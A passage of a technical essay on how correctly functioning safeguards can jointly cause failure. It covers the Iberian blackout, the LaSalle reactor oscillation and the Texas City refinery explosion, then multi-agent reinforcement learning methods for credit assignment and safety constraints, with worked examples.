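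Most protective devices do nothing until a quantity reaches a limit, and then act all at once. The relative gain and the stability margins describe small changes around a normal operating point, where these devices do not act. A system can therefore have good margins and still be close to a chain of disconnections.

On 28 April 2025, a chain of this kind blacked out mainland Spain and Portugal, cutting power to more than 50 million people. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. Its *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) calls the blackout Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage.

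### Why a lightly loaded line raises the voltage

Equipment that supplies reactive power raises the local voltage, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. Bialek, in *Iberian blackout*, explains that a transmission line does both. It supplies a nearly constant amount, $Q_c$, and absorbs an amount that grows with the square of the current $I$ it carries. Its net supply is

$$Q = Q_c - bI^2$$

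where $b$ depends on the line. A heavily loaded line therefore lowers the voltage and a lightly loaded one raises it.

Suppose a line supplies 100 units and absorbs 100 at its present current. If the current halves, the line absorbs only 25 and has a net supply of 75. Connecting an identical line in parallel has a larger effect if the total current stays the same. Together the two lines supply 200 units, but each carries half the current and absorbs 25, so the net supply is 150.

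Grid operators lower the voltage with equipment that absorbs reactive power. Conventional power stations can continuously adjust how much they absorb. Shunt reactors, which are large coils, absorb it in steps as operators switch them on. Spanish rules at the time required the inverters of wind and solar farms to run at a fixed power factor, which keeps reactive power in constant proportion to the useful power delivered. A farm that absorbs 20 units while delivering 100 absorbs 20 whatever the voltage, and 10 if its output halves. Its voltage loop is open, but changes in its output still affect the voltage.

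### Damping the oscillations

Wind and solar farms, mostly in the south-west, supplied about 70% of Spain's generation that day, and the country was exporting about 5 gigawatts. Bialek counts ten conventional plants providing continuous voltage control, fewer than usual. Most were in the centre and north, where they could do little to control voltages in the south.

At 12:03 power flows and voltages began to swing about once every 1.6 seconds, and the swings lasted five minutes. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an account of the panel's report, says that investigators traced them to inverter controls in one area of southern Spain. The West Murray oscillations had a similar origin. A slower swing followed from 12:19 to 12:22, with one cycle every five seconds. This was a well-known pattern in which Spain and Portugal swing against eastern Europe.

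Control-room operators in Spain and France followed a joint procedure for damping such swings. They reduced exports to France and reconnected lines inside Spain, including ten at 400 kilovolts (kV) by Bialek's count. The swings also caused periods of low voltage, so the operators switched off some shunt reactors. These measures damped the oscillations but left more lines connected, with less current in each, and fewer reactors to absorb the surplus reactive power. The voltage rose but stayed within the permitted range.

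Bialek identifies the overlooked interaction between oscillations and voltage as the direct cause of the blackout. According to Power Magazine, the panel concluded that the oscillations helped create the conditions for the blackout but did not directly cause it. The timing favours the panel's view. At 12:32, ten minutes after the second oscillation ended, the main grid's voltage was below 420 kV. The damping measures had reduced the system's safety margin, but something else had to start the final voltage rise.

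### Disconnections that raised the voltage

From 12:32, large wind and solar plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts (MW). Because they ran at a fixed power factor, they also absorbed less reactive power, which raised the voltage. Power Magazine lists electricity market schedule changes as one cause of such rapid reductions. Smaller wind and solar units lost another 208 MW for unknown reasons. Net demand on local networks grew by about 317 MW, partly because rooftop solar systems disconnected automatically when their voltage became too high.

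Three larger losses followed:

| Time | Generation lost | Location |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW | Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW | Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | 928 MW | Segovia, Huelva, Badajoz, Seville and Cáceres |

Many of these plants had been absorbing reactive power. Each disconnection reduced that absorption, which raised the voltage at the remaining plants.

Whether such a cascade stops depends on how close together the protection limits are. Suppose each plant holds the voltage down by 2 kV, and the plants disconnect at 435, 438 and 441 kV. If the voltage reaches 435 kV, the first plant trips and the voltage rises to 437 kV, which is too low to trip the second. But if the limits are 435, 436 and 437 kV, the same rise disconnects both of the other plants. In general, the cascade continues if each trip raises the voltage by at least the gap to the next limit. In both cases,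 testing any one plant alone would show that it disconnects at the correct voltage.

Spanish rules allowed the grid to reach 435 kV at times, but required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service. A plant with the 435 kV limit could therefore follow its rule and still disconnect at a voltage the grid was allowed to reach.

By 12:33:18, Spain had lost more than 2.5 gigawatts of generation. About 58% of the shunt reactors' capacity was in use at 12:32. The remaining reactors could have absorbed some of the surplus reactive power, but operators had to connect them by hand. They had no time to do so, because the losses at Granada and Badajoz were only 19 seconds apart.

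No generators in Portugal had disconnected by this time. Bialek points out that Portugal requires inverters to help control voltage automatically and had no voltage problem of its own. This supports the explanation based on fixed power factors, but the two countries also had different voltage limits, and the disturbance began in Spain.

### Load shedding and the second limit

Losing generation also lowers the grid's frequency, because the remaining generators cannot supply all the demand. If the frequency falls too far, automatic equipment disconnects some consumers to rebalance supply and demand. This equipment began disconnecting consumers in Spain and Portugal at 12:33:19.

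Shedding load was the right response to the falling frequency, but it raised the voltage because many of the disconnected consumers had been absorbing reactive power and the lines carried less current without them. Bialek describes the resulting circle, in which the higher voltage disconnected more generators and the frequency fell further.

The direct-current link to France made the shortage worse. Changing how this link operated had been one of the measures against the oscillations. During the collapse it was in constant-power mode, so it kept exporting electricity from a system that was running short of it. According to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, the alternating-current connection to Morocco tripped at 12:33:20 and the lines to France a second later. The direct-current link was the last to disconnect, at 12:33:24.

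Load shedding probably did not decide the outcome, because the two countries were already losing synchronism with the rest of Europe when it began. The panel found that the defence plans activated as designed but could not stop the cascade. Their designers had prepared mainly for low frequency, and shedding load does not remove excess reactive power.

The panel also simulated the event with much more inertia, the tendency of heavy spinning machines to slow changes in frequency. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's finding that Spain and Portugal would still have lost synchronism. Simulations also showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Together, these model results suggest that voltage was the main problem.

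### Coupling and individual faults in Spain

Not every agent in Spain was individually safe. The table separates actions that followed the rules from those that did not.

| Action or setting | Human or automatic | Did it meet the requirements? |
|---|---|---|
| Measures to damp the oscillations | Human | Yes, they followed the joint procedure |
| Fixed power factor at wind and solar plants | Automatic | Yes, under Spanish rules at the time |
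| Switching shunt reactors | Human | Manual switching was the normal method |
| Voltage support from conventional plants | Automatic | Several plants fell short |
| Overvoltage protection at generating plants | Automatic | Many settings departed from the rules or the system's needs |
| Load shedding | Automatic | Yes |

Conventional plants had to provide the requested amount of reactive power at least 75% of the time, and several did not. The rules set no standard for how quickly plants had to respond to a change, and a plant that fell short faced no financial penalty. Some generators' protection was set to trip below the required voltage. Others disconnected without the delay that would have let a brief peak pass.

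The main grid's voltage alone was a poor guide to whether equipment would trip. The first large trip was at the Granada transformer, which connected a local 220 kV network to the main grid. Its protection detected an overvoltage on the 220 kV side while the main grid was at 417.9 kV, below even the stricter 420 kV limit used elsewhere in Europe. ENTSO-E reports that voltage control in some of these local networks did not match the system's needs. A test that included the local network might therefore have revealed a weakness that a check of the main grid would miss.

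Correcting the faulty settings would have prevented some early disconnections but left the coupling in place. Even plants that followed every rule absorbed less reactive power when their output fell, and some could legally disconnect at 435 kV. The panel concluded that no factor would have caused the collapse alone. The blackout is therefore good evidence that correct actions can aggravate one another, but weaker evidence that the same collapse would have happened if every agent had met its requirements.

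WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025’* (2026) quotes the panel's warning that it could not establish why some generators had tripped because their owners had no fault records. Many events also happened within fractions of a second, and not all the recording clocks agreed closely enough to determine their order. The panel did not assign liability. Bialek reports that Spain's competition and energy regulator opened proceedings against the grid operator and power companies in April 2026.

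To address both kinds of problem, the panel recommends checking protection settings, switching shunt reactors automatically and making generators respond to voltage instead of keeping a fixed power factor. It also recommends that Spain apply the 420 kV limit, which would leave at least 15 kV between the highest normal voltage and the point at which a compliant generator may disconnect.

### Pump trips and cold water at LaSalle

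On 9 March 1988, two automatic protections at the LaSalle nuclear plant in Illinois worked as designed but together made a reactor less stable. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sent inspectors to investigate.

LaSalle's second unit is a boiling-water reactor, in which water turns to steam as it passes up through the core. Liquid water helps sustain the chain reaction, so steam bubbles weaken the reaction. Recirculation pumps push water through the core and sweep the bubbles out. Stopping the pumps leaves more bubbles in the core and quickly reduces power. The plant used a pump shutdown as a backup in case the control rods failed to shut the reactor down.

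According to the NRC's *Augmented Inspection Team Report* (1988), the reactor was running steadily at 84% power when a technician testing a water-level instrument opened the wrong valves. The technician noticed the mistake and closed the valves, but closing them sent a pressure pulse through a pipe shared with other instruments. Those instruments briefly showed a low water level, so the backup protection stopped both recirculation pumps. Power fell to about 40%, but the control rods stayed in their high-power position. Operators and engineers knew that low flow with the rods in this position could make some reactors of this type unstable.

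The drop in power also reduced the flow of steam to the turbine. A series of feedwater heaters normally uses some of that steam to warm the water returning to the reactor. The sudden change upset the water levels in the heaters, and their controls began to shut off the steam to keep water from entering and damaging the turbine. The first heater lost its steam 31 seconds after the pumps stopped.

The returning water cooled by about 45°F in four minutes. Colder water produces fewer bubbles, which strengthens the nuclear reaction. Power rose from 40% to 43% with no increase in flow, further reducing the reactor's stability margin. The action that protected the turbine therefore worked against the one that had reduced the reactor's power.

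Almost five minutes after the pumps stopped, the power began to oscillate. A change in power alters the number of bubbles, and the disturbance takes about two seconds to travel up the core, changing the power again as it goes. On the control-room recorders, the power appeared to swing between 25% and 50% of full power, but a faster recorder showed swings between 20% and about 95%. The swings were still growing when the reactor automatically shut down at 118%, nearly seven minutes after the pumps had stopped.

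### A filter that hid the oscillation

The reactor also had a shutdown limit that fell with the flow from the recirculation pumps. With both pumps stopped, this limit was 51%, well below the peaks of the oscillation. But the shutdown circuit first smoothed the power signal over about six seconds so that brief, harmless spikes wouldn't shut down the reactor.

A simple filter with a time constant of six seconds reduces swings at LaSalle's frequency of 0.45 cycles a second to about 6% of their original size. The filtered signal peaked at about 42% to 45%, below the 51% limit. The reactor shut down only when a separate, unfiltered signal reached 118%.

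The filter was reasonable for its original purpose because fuel heats and cools much more slowly than the nuclear reaction changes. The inspectors estimated that the heat leaving the fuel swung by less than a tenth as much as the measured power. Tests of the cooling water showed no sign of fuel damage. The event therefore exceeded a shutdown limit but not the fuel's own limits.

The inspectors were less confident about future events. At LaSalle the whole core oscillated together, but different regions can also swing in opposite directions. Detectors that average the regions may then show little change even when the local swings are large.

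### Whether the LaSalle failure was a coincidence

The inspectors found that whenever both recirculation pumps tripped at high power, the expected result, through the steam system, was a loss of feedwater heating. The plant's owner had initially said that the event required two abnormal conditions, high power without the pumps and the loss of heating. The event would have been unlikely if those conditions were independent.

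It is harder to measure how much the colder water contributed. Power stayed steady for several minutes after the pumps stopped and began to swing as the water cooled, which suggests that cooling mattered. Wulff, Cheng and colleagues at Brookhaven National Laboratory simulated the event and attributed the oscillation to a combination of low flow, cold feedwater and an uneven distribution of power in the core. But stopping the pumps had already created conditions where instability was possible, so the automatic heater shutdown may have hastened the oscillation more than it caused it.

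The reactor had also passed an individual check of its stability. Engineers had calculated a decay ratio, the size of each swing divided by the size of the one before. A value below 1 means that swings die out, and the NRC accepted calculated values below 0.8 as evidence of stability. LaSalle's calculated ratio was 0.60, so each swing should have been 40% smaller than the last, but during the event the swings grew.

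General Electric, the reactor's manufacturer, repeated the calculation with data from the event and found that the result depended strongly on the power distribution, flow and water temperature. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 88-39* (1988) concluded that the licensing calculation did not reliably predict stability under all operating conditions. The calculation had predicted stability for a state that the plant's own protections could move the reactor out of.

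In 1984 General Electric had advised operators to insert control rods immediately after a pump trip, but LaSalle had not put the advice into its procedures, partly because the calculated margin looked so large. When the oscillation began, the operators recognised it but did not know the best response. They tried twice to restart a pump and failed, probably because a protective interlock blocked the start. They were preparing to shut the reactor down by hand when it shut down automatically.

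General Electric had already considered part of the conflict in a 1979 study of control rod failure. The company accepted possible damage to the fuel's metal casing from long oscillations, because stopping the pumps would limit the energy released into the containment. At LaSalle the rods were working, so the pump trip brought the risk of oscillation without that benefit. After the event, the NRC required the operators to shut the reactor down by hand whenever both pumps stopped. Later procedures allowed them to insert selected rods first if the reactor remained stable.

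### Draining a column at Texas City

Human decisions played a much larger part in the explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City on 23 March 2005. *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the US Chemical Safety Board's report, describes how workers overfilled a distillation column while restarting it. An operator then tried to drain the column, but this helped to heat the liquid inside, and the level continued to rise.

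A valve controlled how much liquid left the bottom of the 170-foot-tall column. The startup procedure required an automatic controller to operate the valve, but the operator kept it closed by hand, partly because of a misunderstanding about where to send the product. The operator also wanted to keep plenty of liquid in the column, because liquid from the bottom also flowed through a furnace whose tubes could overheat if the flow stopped. This precaution for the furnace helped overfill the column.

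The operator could not tell how full it was. The level instrument covered only the bottom 9 feet and gave false readings, one of the two high-level alarms had failed, and residue had made the sight glass unreadable. At 12:42 p.m. the instrument showed 8 feet of liquid when the true level was 140 feet.

By then, pressure in the column had risen, and the operator was concerned that no liquid was leaving the bottom. The operator began opening the valve, and liquid started to flow out at 12:59. On its way to storage, this hot liquid passed through a heat exchanger that warmed the feed entering the column, which saved energy in normal operation. With the feed now hotter, the liquid above the inlet heated rapidly, expanded and began to form vapour bubbles.

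At 1:04 p.m., liquid was leaving the column at 27,500 barrels a day and entering at about 20,500. In a column this wide, that difference would lower the level by only about 2 feet in ten minutes. Instead, the level rose from 158 feet to the top, even though the column contained less material than before, and liquid spilled into the overhead pipe at 1:14.

The CSB's account therefore supports the conclusion that draining the column also delivered heat through the exchanger, which raised the column's level. But the furnace had also been warming the column for about three hours. Stopping the feed would have reduced the inflow without sending more hot liquid through the exchanger, but nobody did this.

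The case is weak evidence about individually safe agents, because several parts of the system had already failed. The automatic level controller might have prevented the overflow even with the faulty instrument. The procedure called for a level reading of 50%, and the readings that day stayed above 75% until the column overflowed. The controller would therefore have kept acting to let liquid out.

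A second protective action followed automatically. The weight of liquid in the overhead pipe raised the pressure at three relief valves about 150 feet below the top of the column, and they opened to protect the column. The valves worked, but they released about 51,900 gallons of flammable liquid into a disposal system designed to receive mostly vapour from them. The liquid filled a drum and shot out of its open stack. The resulting vapour cloud ignited at 1:20 p.m., most likely at an idling truck, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

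## What shared rewards teach each agent, and what they hide

In the failures described so far, people wrote the controllers' rules or made the decisions themselves. Agents can also learn how to respond through reinforcement learning, by trying actions and gradually favouring those that earned a high reward. Designers often give agents that learn as a team one shared reward. This gives them the same goal, but the agents cannot tell from it how much their own actions contributed to the result.

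### When an average hides a disaster

Suppose two agents each control a lever that can be set low or high. The team earns 2 if exactly one lever is high, 0 if neither is, and −30 if both are. Each agent observes only its own action and the team's reward.

The simplest learner estimates the value of an action by averaging the rewards that followed it. Those rewards also depended on the partner, so the average reflects whatever the partner happened to be doing. If the partner goes high with probability $p$, the averages are

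$$\text{high: } 2(1-p) - 30p = 2 - 32p, \qquad \text{low: } 2p$$

Going high has a positive average reward if the partner goes high less than 1 time in 16. It beats staying low if the partner goes high less than 1 time in 17.

Learning agents also explore, meaning they sometimes try actions that don't currently look best. Suppose both agents normally stay low but try high 5% of the time. Each finds that going high earns 0.4 on average and staying low earns 0.1, so both switch to high and lose 30 together. Each agent's estimates were correct while its partner stayed low 95% of the time, but became wrong when the partner switched too.

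With 10% exploration, going high would have averaged −1.2 and both agents would have stayed low. But designers usually reduce exploration as training goes on so that the agents can settle. In this game, agents that had correctly learned to stay low would then learn that going high is better, which is dangerous. An agent may also have too little experience to detect the danger. After trying high ten times with a partner that explores 5% of the time, it has a 60% chance of never having experienced the disaster.

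Zhong, Kuba and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give a milder game with the same structure, in which the team loses only 1 when both agents act. If each agent has been choosing not to act more than 60% of the time, both switch to acting at once and get the worst possible result.

The disaster depends on both agents making a large change at the same time. If one switches to high first, the other learns that staying low is now better, and the team earns 2 from then on. Which agent goes high is then arbitrary, and agents from different teams may have learned incompatible conventions. If both change gradually, going high loses its advantage once each agent goes high 1 time in 17, and small differences can then lead one to go high and the other to stay low.

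### When an average hides the best result

Averaging can also make agents avoid the best joint action. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, show this with their climbing game. Agent A chooses a column, agent B chooses a row, and both receive the reward in that cell:

| | a0 | a1 | a2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| b0 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| b1 | −30 | 7 | 6 |
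| b2 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

While B is still choosing at random, A's three actions average −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7. A therefore prefers a2, and B prefers b2 for the same reason, so they start by earning 5. B then learns that b1 earns 6 when A plays a2, and once B switches to b1, A learns that a1 earns 7. They stay at 7 because the team would get −30 if either agent tried for the 11 alone. For a0 to look best to A, B would have to choose b0 instead of b1 more than about 77% of the time. *Analysing Factorizations of Action-Value Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the term relative overgeneralization for this tendency to undervalue an action that earns a high reward only when everyone coordinates.

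Letting the agents see each other's actions does not solve the problem. Claus and Boutilier tested agents that learned a separate value for every combination of actions. These agents still had to guess what their partner would do, and because they based the guess on the partner's past choices, they ended up with much the same averages.

A more recent approach uses a critic, a program that estimates future reward during training and is not used afterwards. A centralised critic can see every agent's action. The 2024 paper *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* uses the climbing game to show that a centralised critic and separate critics push each agent in the same direction on average. At the start of training, that direction is towards the safe third action.

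Claus and Boutilier also tried optimistic agents, which judged each action by the best reward it could bring if the partner cooperated. In a game with two equally good outcomes, purely optimistic agents did badly because they could not settle on one of them. Agents that combined optimism with the partner's past choices found a best outcome every time. Pure optimism would be dangerous in the high-high game, where either action can earn 2 if the partner chooses the right one. The agents would therefore choose at random, and both would go high one time in four.

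### Working out each agent's contribution

Credit assignment means working out how much each agent's action contributed to a shared result. One method, difference rewards, compares the team's reward with the reward it would have received if one agent had taken a default action instead. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, write this for agent $a$ as

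$$D^a = r(s, \mathbf{u}) - r\big(s, (\mathbf{u}^{-a}, c^a)\big)$$

Here $s$ is the state of the system, $\mathbf{u}$ is all the agents' actions, $\mathbf{u}^{-a}$ is the other agents' actions, and $c^a$ is agent $a$'s default action. The subtracted term does not depend on agent $a$'s action, so any action that raises $D^a$ also raises the team's reward. In a large team, the subtraction removes much of the noise that the other agents' actions add to the score.

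In the high-high game, with staying low as the default action, an agent that goes high receives a difference reward of 2 if its partner is low and −32 if its partner is high. If its partner goes high with probability $p$, the average is $2 - 34p$, which equals the gap between the two averages calculated earlier. At 5% exploration this is 0.3, so both agents still learn to go high. The difference reward gives each agent exact credit for its action only if its partner keeps behaving as before.

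Difference rewards need a simulator, or an estimate of the reward, to calculate what would have happened, and someone has to choose the default. Foerster and colleagues' method, COMA, avoids both problems. A centralised critic learns a value $Q$ for each combination of actions. For each agent, COMA then holds the other agents' actions fixed, averages $Q$ over the actions this agent might have taken, and subtracts the average:

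$$A^a(s, \mathbf{u}) = Q(s, \mathbf{u}) - \sum_{u'} \pi^a(u')\, Q\big(s, (\mathbf{u}^{-a}, u')\big)$$

The weight $\pi^a(u')$ is the probability that the agent would choose action $u'$. The result is the action's advantage, or how much better it was than the agent's usual behaviour. At 5% exploration, going high has an advantage of 1.9 if the partner is low and −30.4 if the partner is high. Weighting these values by how often each case happens gives about +0.29, so COMA also reinforces going high. Subtracting the average makes learning less noisy but does not change its expected direction.

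In simulated battles from the video game StarCraft, COMA still performed significantly better on average than comparable methods, and its best teams were competitive with central controllers that could see the whole battlefield.

### Splitting the team's value into parts

Value decomposition takes another approach. It estimates the team's value by combining one number for each agent's action, so that each agent can simply choose the action with its own highest number. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, add the numbers together. Their method, VDN, was partly a response to the "lazy agent" problem, in which one agent learns a useful role and another learns to do little. *QMIX* (2018) allows any combining formula in which raising one agent's number never lowers the total:

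$$\text{VDN: } Q_{tot} = \sum_a Q_a, \qquad \text{QMIX: } Q_{tot} = f(Q_1, \dots, Q_n), \quad \frac{\partial f}{\partial Q_a} \ge 0$$

Because of this condition, QMIX cannot represent payoffs where an agent's best action depends on what the others do at the same moment. In the high-high game, for example, going high is better if the partner goes low and worse if the partner goes high. The table shows the closest fit each formula allows when both agents explore 5% of the time and each outcome is weighted by how often it occurs.

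| Outcome | Frequency | True reward | VDN's estimate | QMIX's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither high | 90.25% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| One high | 9.5% | 2 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Both high | 0.25% | −30 | 0.69 | −30 |

VDN assigns its highest value to the disaster, in which both agents choose high, because it predicts a slightly higher reward for each agent's high action and adds the two predictions. QMIX's more flexible formula can fit the disaster's reward exactly, but then it has to give the other three combinations the same value. Under QMIX, both agents stay low, which is safe but misses the reward of 2.

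Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Weighted QMIX*, show that this kind of error does not come from too little data. They gave an idealised QMIX the true value of every joint action in the following game:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| Action 2 | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| Action 3 | −12 | 0 | 0 |

The closest fit rates the best joint action at −12 instead of 8, because a higher estimate would increase the errors in the neighbouring cells. More exploration may not help, because *MAVEN* (2019) proves that it can lower QMIX's chance of learning the best action when training time is fixed.

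Rashid and colleagues address this by giving less weight to errors on inferior joint actions. They prove that, with suitable weights, the fit always identifies the best joint action. However, the estimates for inferior actions are likely to be less accurate. That is acceptable for agents that always choose the best action, but it makes the estimates a poor guide to how bad a mistake would be.

### Exact credit and too many corrections

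Even when every agent knows exactly how its lever affects the reward, the team can become unstable. Suppose $n$ agents each set a lever $x_i$, the sum of the levers is $S$, and the target for the sum is 1. The shared reward is $-\tfrac{1}{2}(S-1)^2$. Increasing any lever slightly changes the reward at the rate $-(S-1)$, so every agent can calculate its own effect exactly. Each then corrects a fraction $h$ of the error:

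$$x_i \leftarrow x_i - h(S-1)$$

All $n$ agents make this correction at once, so the error is multiplied each time by

$$1 - nh$$

The error shrinks to zero only if this factor is between −1 and 1. One agent is therefore stable for any positive $h$ below 2, but $n$ agents are stable only for positive $h$ below $2/n$. The table shows what happens at $h = 1$ if the sum starts at 0.

| Agents | Error after 1, 2 and 3 steps | Stable if $h$ is below |
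|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 2 |
| 2 | +1, −1, +1 | 1 |
| 3 | +2, −4, +8 | 0.67 |
| 10 | +9, −81, +729 | 0.2 |

With $h = 1$, an agent corrects the whole error in one step when it is tested alone or when the other agents hold their levers still. When two such agents act together, the error oscillates forever, and with three it diverges. Adding agents can also make a working team fail. At $h = 0.5$, the error settles with three agents, oscillates forever with four and diverges with five, even though the original three are unchanged.

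Taking turns solves this problem. Each turn multiplies the error by $1-h$, so the system is stable with any number of agents as long as $h$ is below 2. At $h = 1$, the first agent removes the error and the rest have nothing left to correct. The people in the shower also took turns, but their swings could still grow because each was correcting a different quantity. Here all the agents are correcting the same error, so when one agent reduces it, they all benefit.

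### Updating one agent at a time

Agents can also coordinate their learning by taking turns. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with two agents whose shared reward is the product of their actions. Agent 1's actions average −0.25 and agent 2's average 0.25, so the expected reward is −0.06. A trust region limits how much an agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) may change in one update, and here it lets each average move by up to 1.

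Agent 1 can improve the reward by moving up, because agent 2's average is positive, and agent 2 can improve it by moving down, because agent 1's average is negative. If both move by 1, their averages become 0.75 and −0.75, and the expected reward falls to −0.56. If agent 1 moves first, agent 2 should then move up instead, to 1.25, which raises the expected reward to 0.94.

Kuba and colleagues' method, HATRPO, extends this to any number of agents. It relies on the fact that a joint action's advantage is a sum of individual ones, provided that each agent's advantage takes account of the actions already chosen by the agents before it. For two agents,

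$$A(a_1, a_2) = A_1(a_1) + A_2(a_2 \mid a_1)$$

In the high-high game at 5% exploration, agent 1's advantage for going high is about 0.29. If agent 1 goes high, agent 2's advantage is 1.6 for staying low and −30.4 for going high, so agent 2 stays low. The −30.4 clearly shows the disaster that separate averages had hidden.

In each round, the agents update in random order. Each maximises its expected advantage, given the new policies of the agents before it, minus a penalty for changing its own policy. An agent can always score zero by changing nothing, so its best update never scores below zero. Kuba and colleagues prove that the team's expected reward therefore never falls from one round to the next. They also prove that the policies approach Nash equilibria, where no agent can improve the result by changing alone. The equilibrium a team reaches need not be the best available. In the climbing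 game, the pair of actions that earns 7 is an equilibrium, so a team could stay there without contradicting the theorem.

The proof assumes that every agent sees the full state, that the advantages are exact, and that each agent keeps some minimum probability of taking every action. It also applies only to the average reward. Suppose the minimum probability in the high-high game is 5%. Before the update, each agent goes high 5% of the time. Afterwards, agent 1 goes high 95% of the time, while agent 2 still does so 5% of the time. The average reward rises from 0.12 to 0.39, as the theorem guarantees, but the disaster becomes 19 times as frequent, up from 0.25% to 4.75% of attempts. The disaster would disappear only if the agents stopped exploring.

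The theoretical penalty is also too strict for practical use. If each step of delay reduces a reward's weight by 1%, the penalty's multiplier is 39,600 times the largest advantage. The practical version of HATRPO instead limits the average change in policy and estimates the advantages from samples, so the guarantee holds only approximately.

Kuba and colleagues' experiments measured reward, not safety. On three StarCraft tasks, HATRPO and the methods it was compared with all reached a 100% win rate, so those results don't show which method is better. On simulated robots whose body parts belonged to different agents, HATRPO got higher rewards than the other methods, by a margin that grew with the number of agents. Two of those other methods, IPPO and MAPPO, made all the agents share one policy, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of updating the agents in turn.

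*SeeUPO* (2026) gives a stronger guarantee for decisions made over several turns in a fixed order. It treats the turns as separate agents, updates the last turn's agent first, and proves that the team reaches the best possible result if the environment does not change state between turns. A fixed order would help in the climbing game because if B acted after seeing A's choice, B would learn to answer a0 with b0, and A would then learn that a0 is worth 11. Agents that move their levers at the same time don't have this advantage.

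### Adding limits on safety costs

The high-high example suggests keeping safety separate from the reward. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) gives each agent one or more costs, such as one for entering a forbidden area, and limits the expected total of each. Its method, MACPO, updates the agents in turn, as HATRPO does, but also requires each agent to keep its costs within the limits.

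One agent's update can raise another's costs by changing the situations that the other meets. Gu and colleagues therefore prove a bound on agent $i$'s expected cost $J_i$ after all the agents have updated:

$$J_i(\text{new}) \le J_i(\text{old}) + L_i + \nu_i \sum_{h=1}^{n} D_h$$

$L_i$ is the estimated effect of agent $i$'s own change, $D_h$ measures how much agent $h$'s policy has changed, and $\nu_i$ is a safety factor. The sum works like a shared allowance, so every change leaves the later agents less room to change. If the agents follow the exact procedure, the expected reward never falls and every expected cost stays within its limit after every update.

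The guarantee assumes that an agent's cost at any moment depends only on the state and its own action. The loss in the high-high game depends on both levers at once, so it does not directly fit this assumption. A designer could instead record the damage as part of the next state and assign the cost there. Gu and colleagues do not regard the assumption as unrealistic, since one agent's action can still raise another's later costs. Their example is a car that runs a red light and disrupts traffic, endangering others soon afterwards.

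The limits also apply to averages, so a team limited to 0.01 accidents per run can have one accident in every hundred runs and still comply.

Like HATRPO, MACPO uses approximations in practice, so an update can break a cost limit. When that happens, the next update only reduces the cost, without trying to increase reward. Gu and colleagues also tested a simpler method, MAPPO-Lagrangian, which adds a weighted penalty for each cost and raises the weight while the cost is above its limit. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that this method does not guarantee hard limits and that MACPO needs a lot of computation.

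The experiments used simulated walking robots and a pair of robot arms, with different agents controlling different parts. Some teams began with unsafe policies. Both safe methods quickly reduced unsafe behavior to zero or nearly zero, while three methods trained without safety limits kept violating those limits. But no safe team earned more reward than HAPPO, a method without safety limits that is closely related to HATRPO.

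### Sharing the blame for one violation

*SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) studies limits that apply to the whole team. In its main example, three agents push a package towards a goal without letting it touch an obstacle. Penalizing each agent equally when the package hits the obstacle can create a deadlock. One agent needs to push sideways while the others keep pushing forwards, but equal penalties discourage all three alike.

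SafeDiSTL measures how deeply the package overlaps an obstacle and charges the team only when the overlap exceeds its previous worst value in that run. It then uses a mathematical model of the movement to calculate how strongly each agent's action affected the run's safety margin. If $z_i$ is the strength of agent $i$'s effect and $\Delta c$ is the new cost, agent $i$'s charge is

$$c_i = n\,\Delta c\, \frac{z_i}{z_1 + \dots + z_n}$$

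Suppose the cost rises by 6 and the three agents' effects are in the ratio 4 to 1 to 1. The method redistributes this cost as 12, 3 and 3, which keeps the average at 6. The calculation ignores the direction of each effect, so an agent pushing the package away from the obstacle can receive the same cost as one pushing it closer.

The table gives the share of runs in which the package reached the goal without touching an obstacle, averaged over six training runs.

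| Method | 1 obstacle | 2 obstacles | 3 obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO, with no safety limit | 8.8% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| MACPO | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 7.0% | 4.5% | 2.2% |
| SafeDiSTL | 35.6% | 16.2% | 3.5% |

Better credit assignment helped a great deal with one obstacle, but no method was close to safe with three. MACPO never delivered the package, and it avoided contact in only 9% of the runs with one obstacle. This is consistent with Gu and colleagues' theorem, which covers the exact procedure, not its neural-network approximation. Zheng and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves, so differences in tuning may explain part of the gap.

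MACPO did much better in a simulated road network, where six agents controlled how many vehicles entered a shared central area. All three safe methods almost eliminated overcrowding, but SafeDiSTL let the most traffic through. It kept 71% of the traffic that MAPPO had let through without a limit, compared with 48% for MACPO and 43% for MAPPO-Lagrangian. In this test, more accurate credit mainly reduced how much traffic had to be held back to prevent overcrowding.

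None of these methods guarantees that an individual run will be safe. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) does, by using a controller for each agent to enforce safety limits instead of relying on the agent to learn them. The controller keeps the agent within its own limits while compensating for its neighbours' movements. The learned policy can influence the agent's motion only within those limits, so training on a misleading average cannot lead the agent to break them. If every agent starts within its limits and certain standard assumptions hold, the whole team stays safe at all times.

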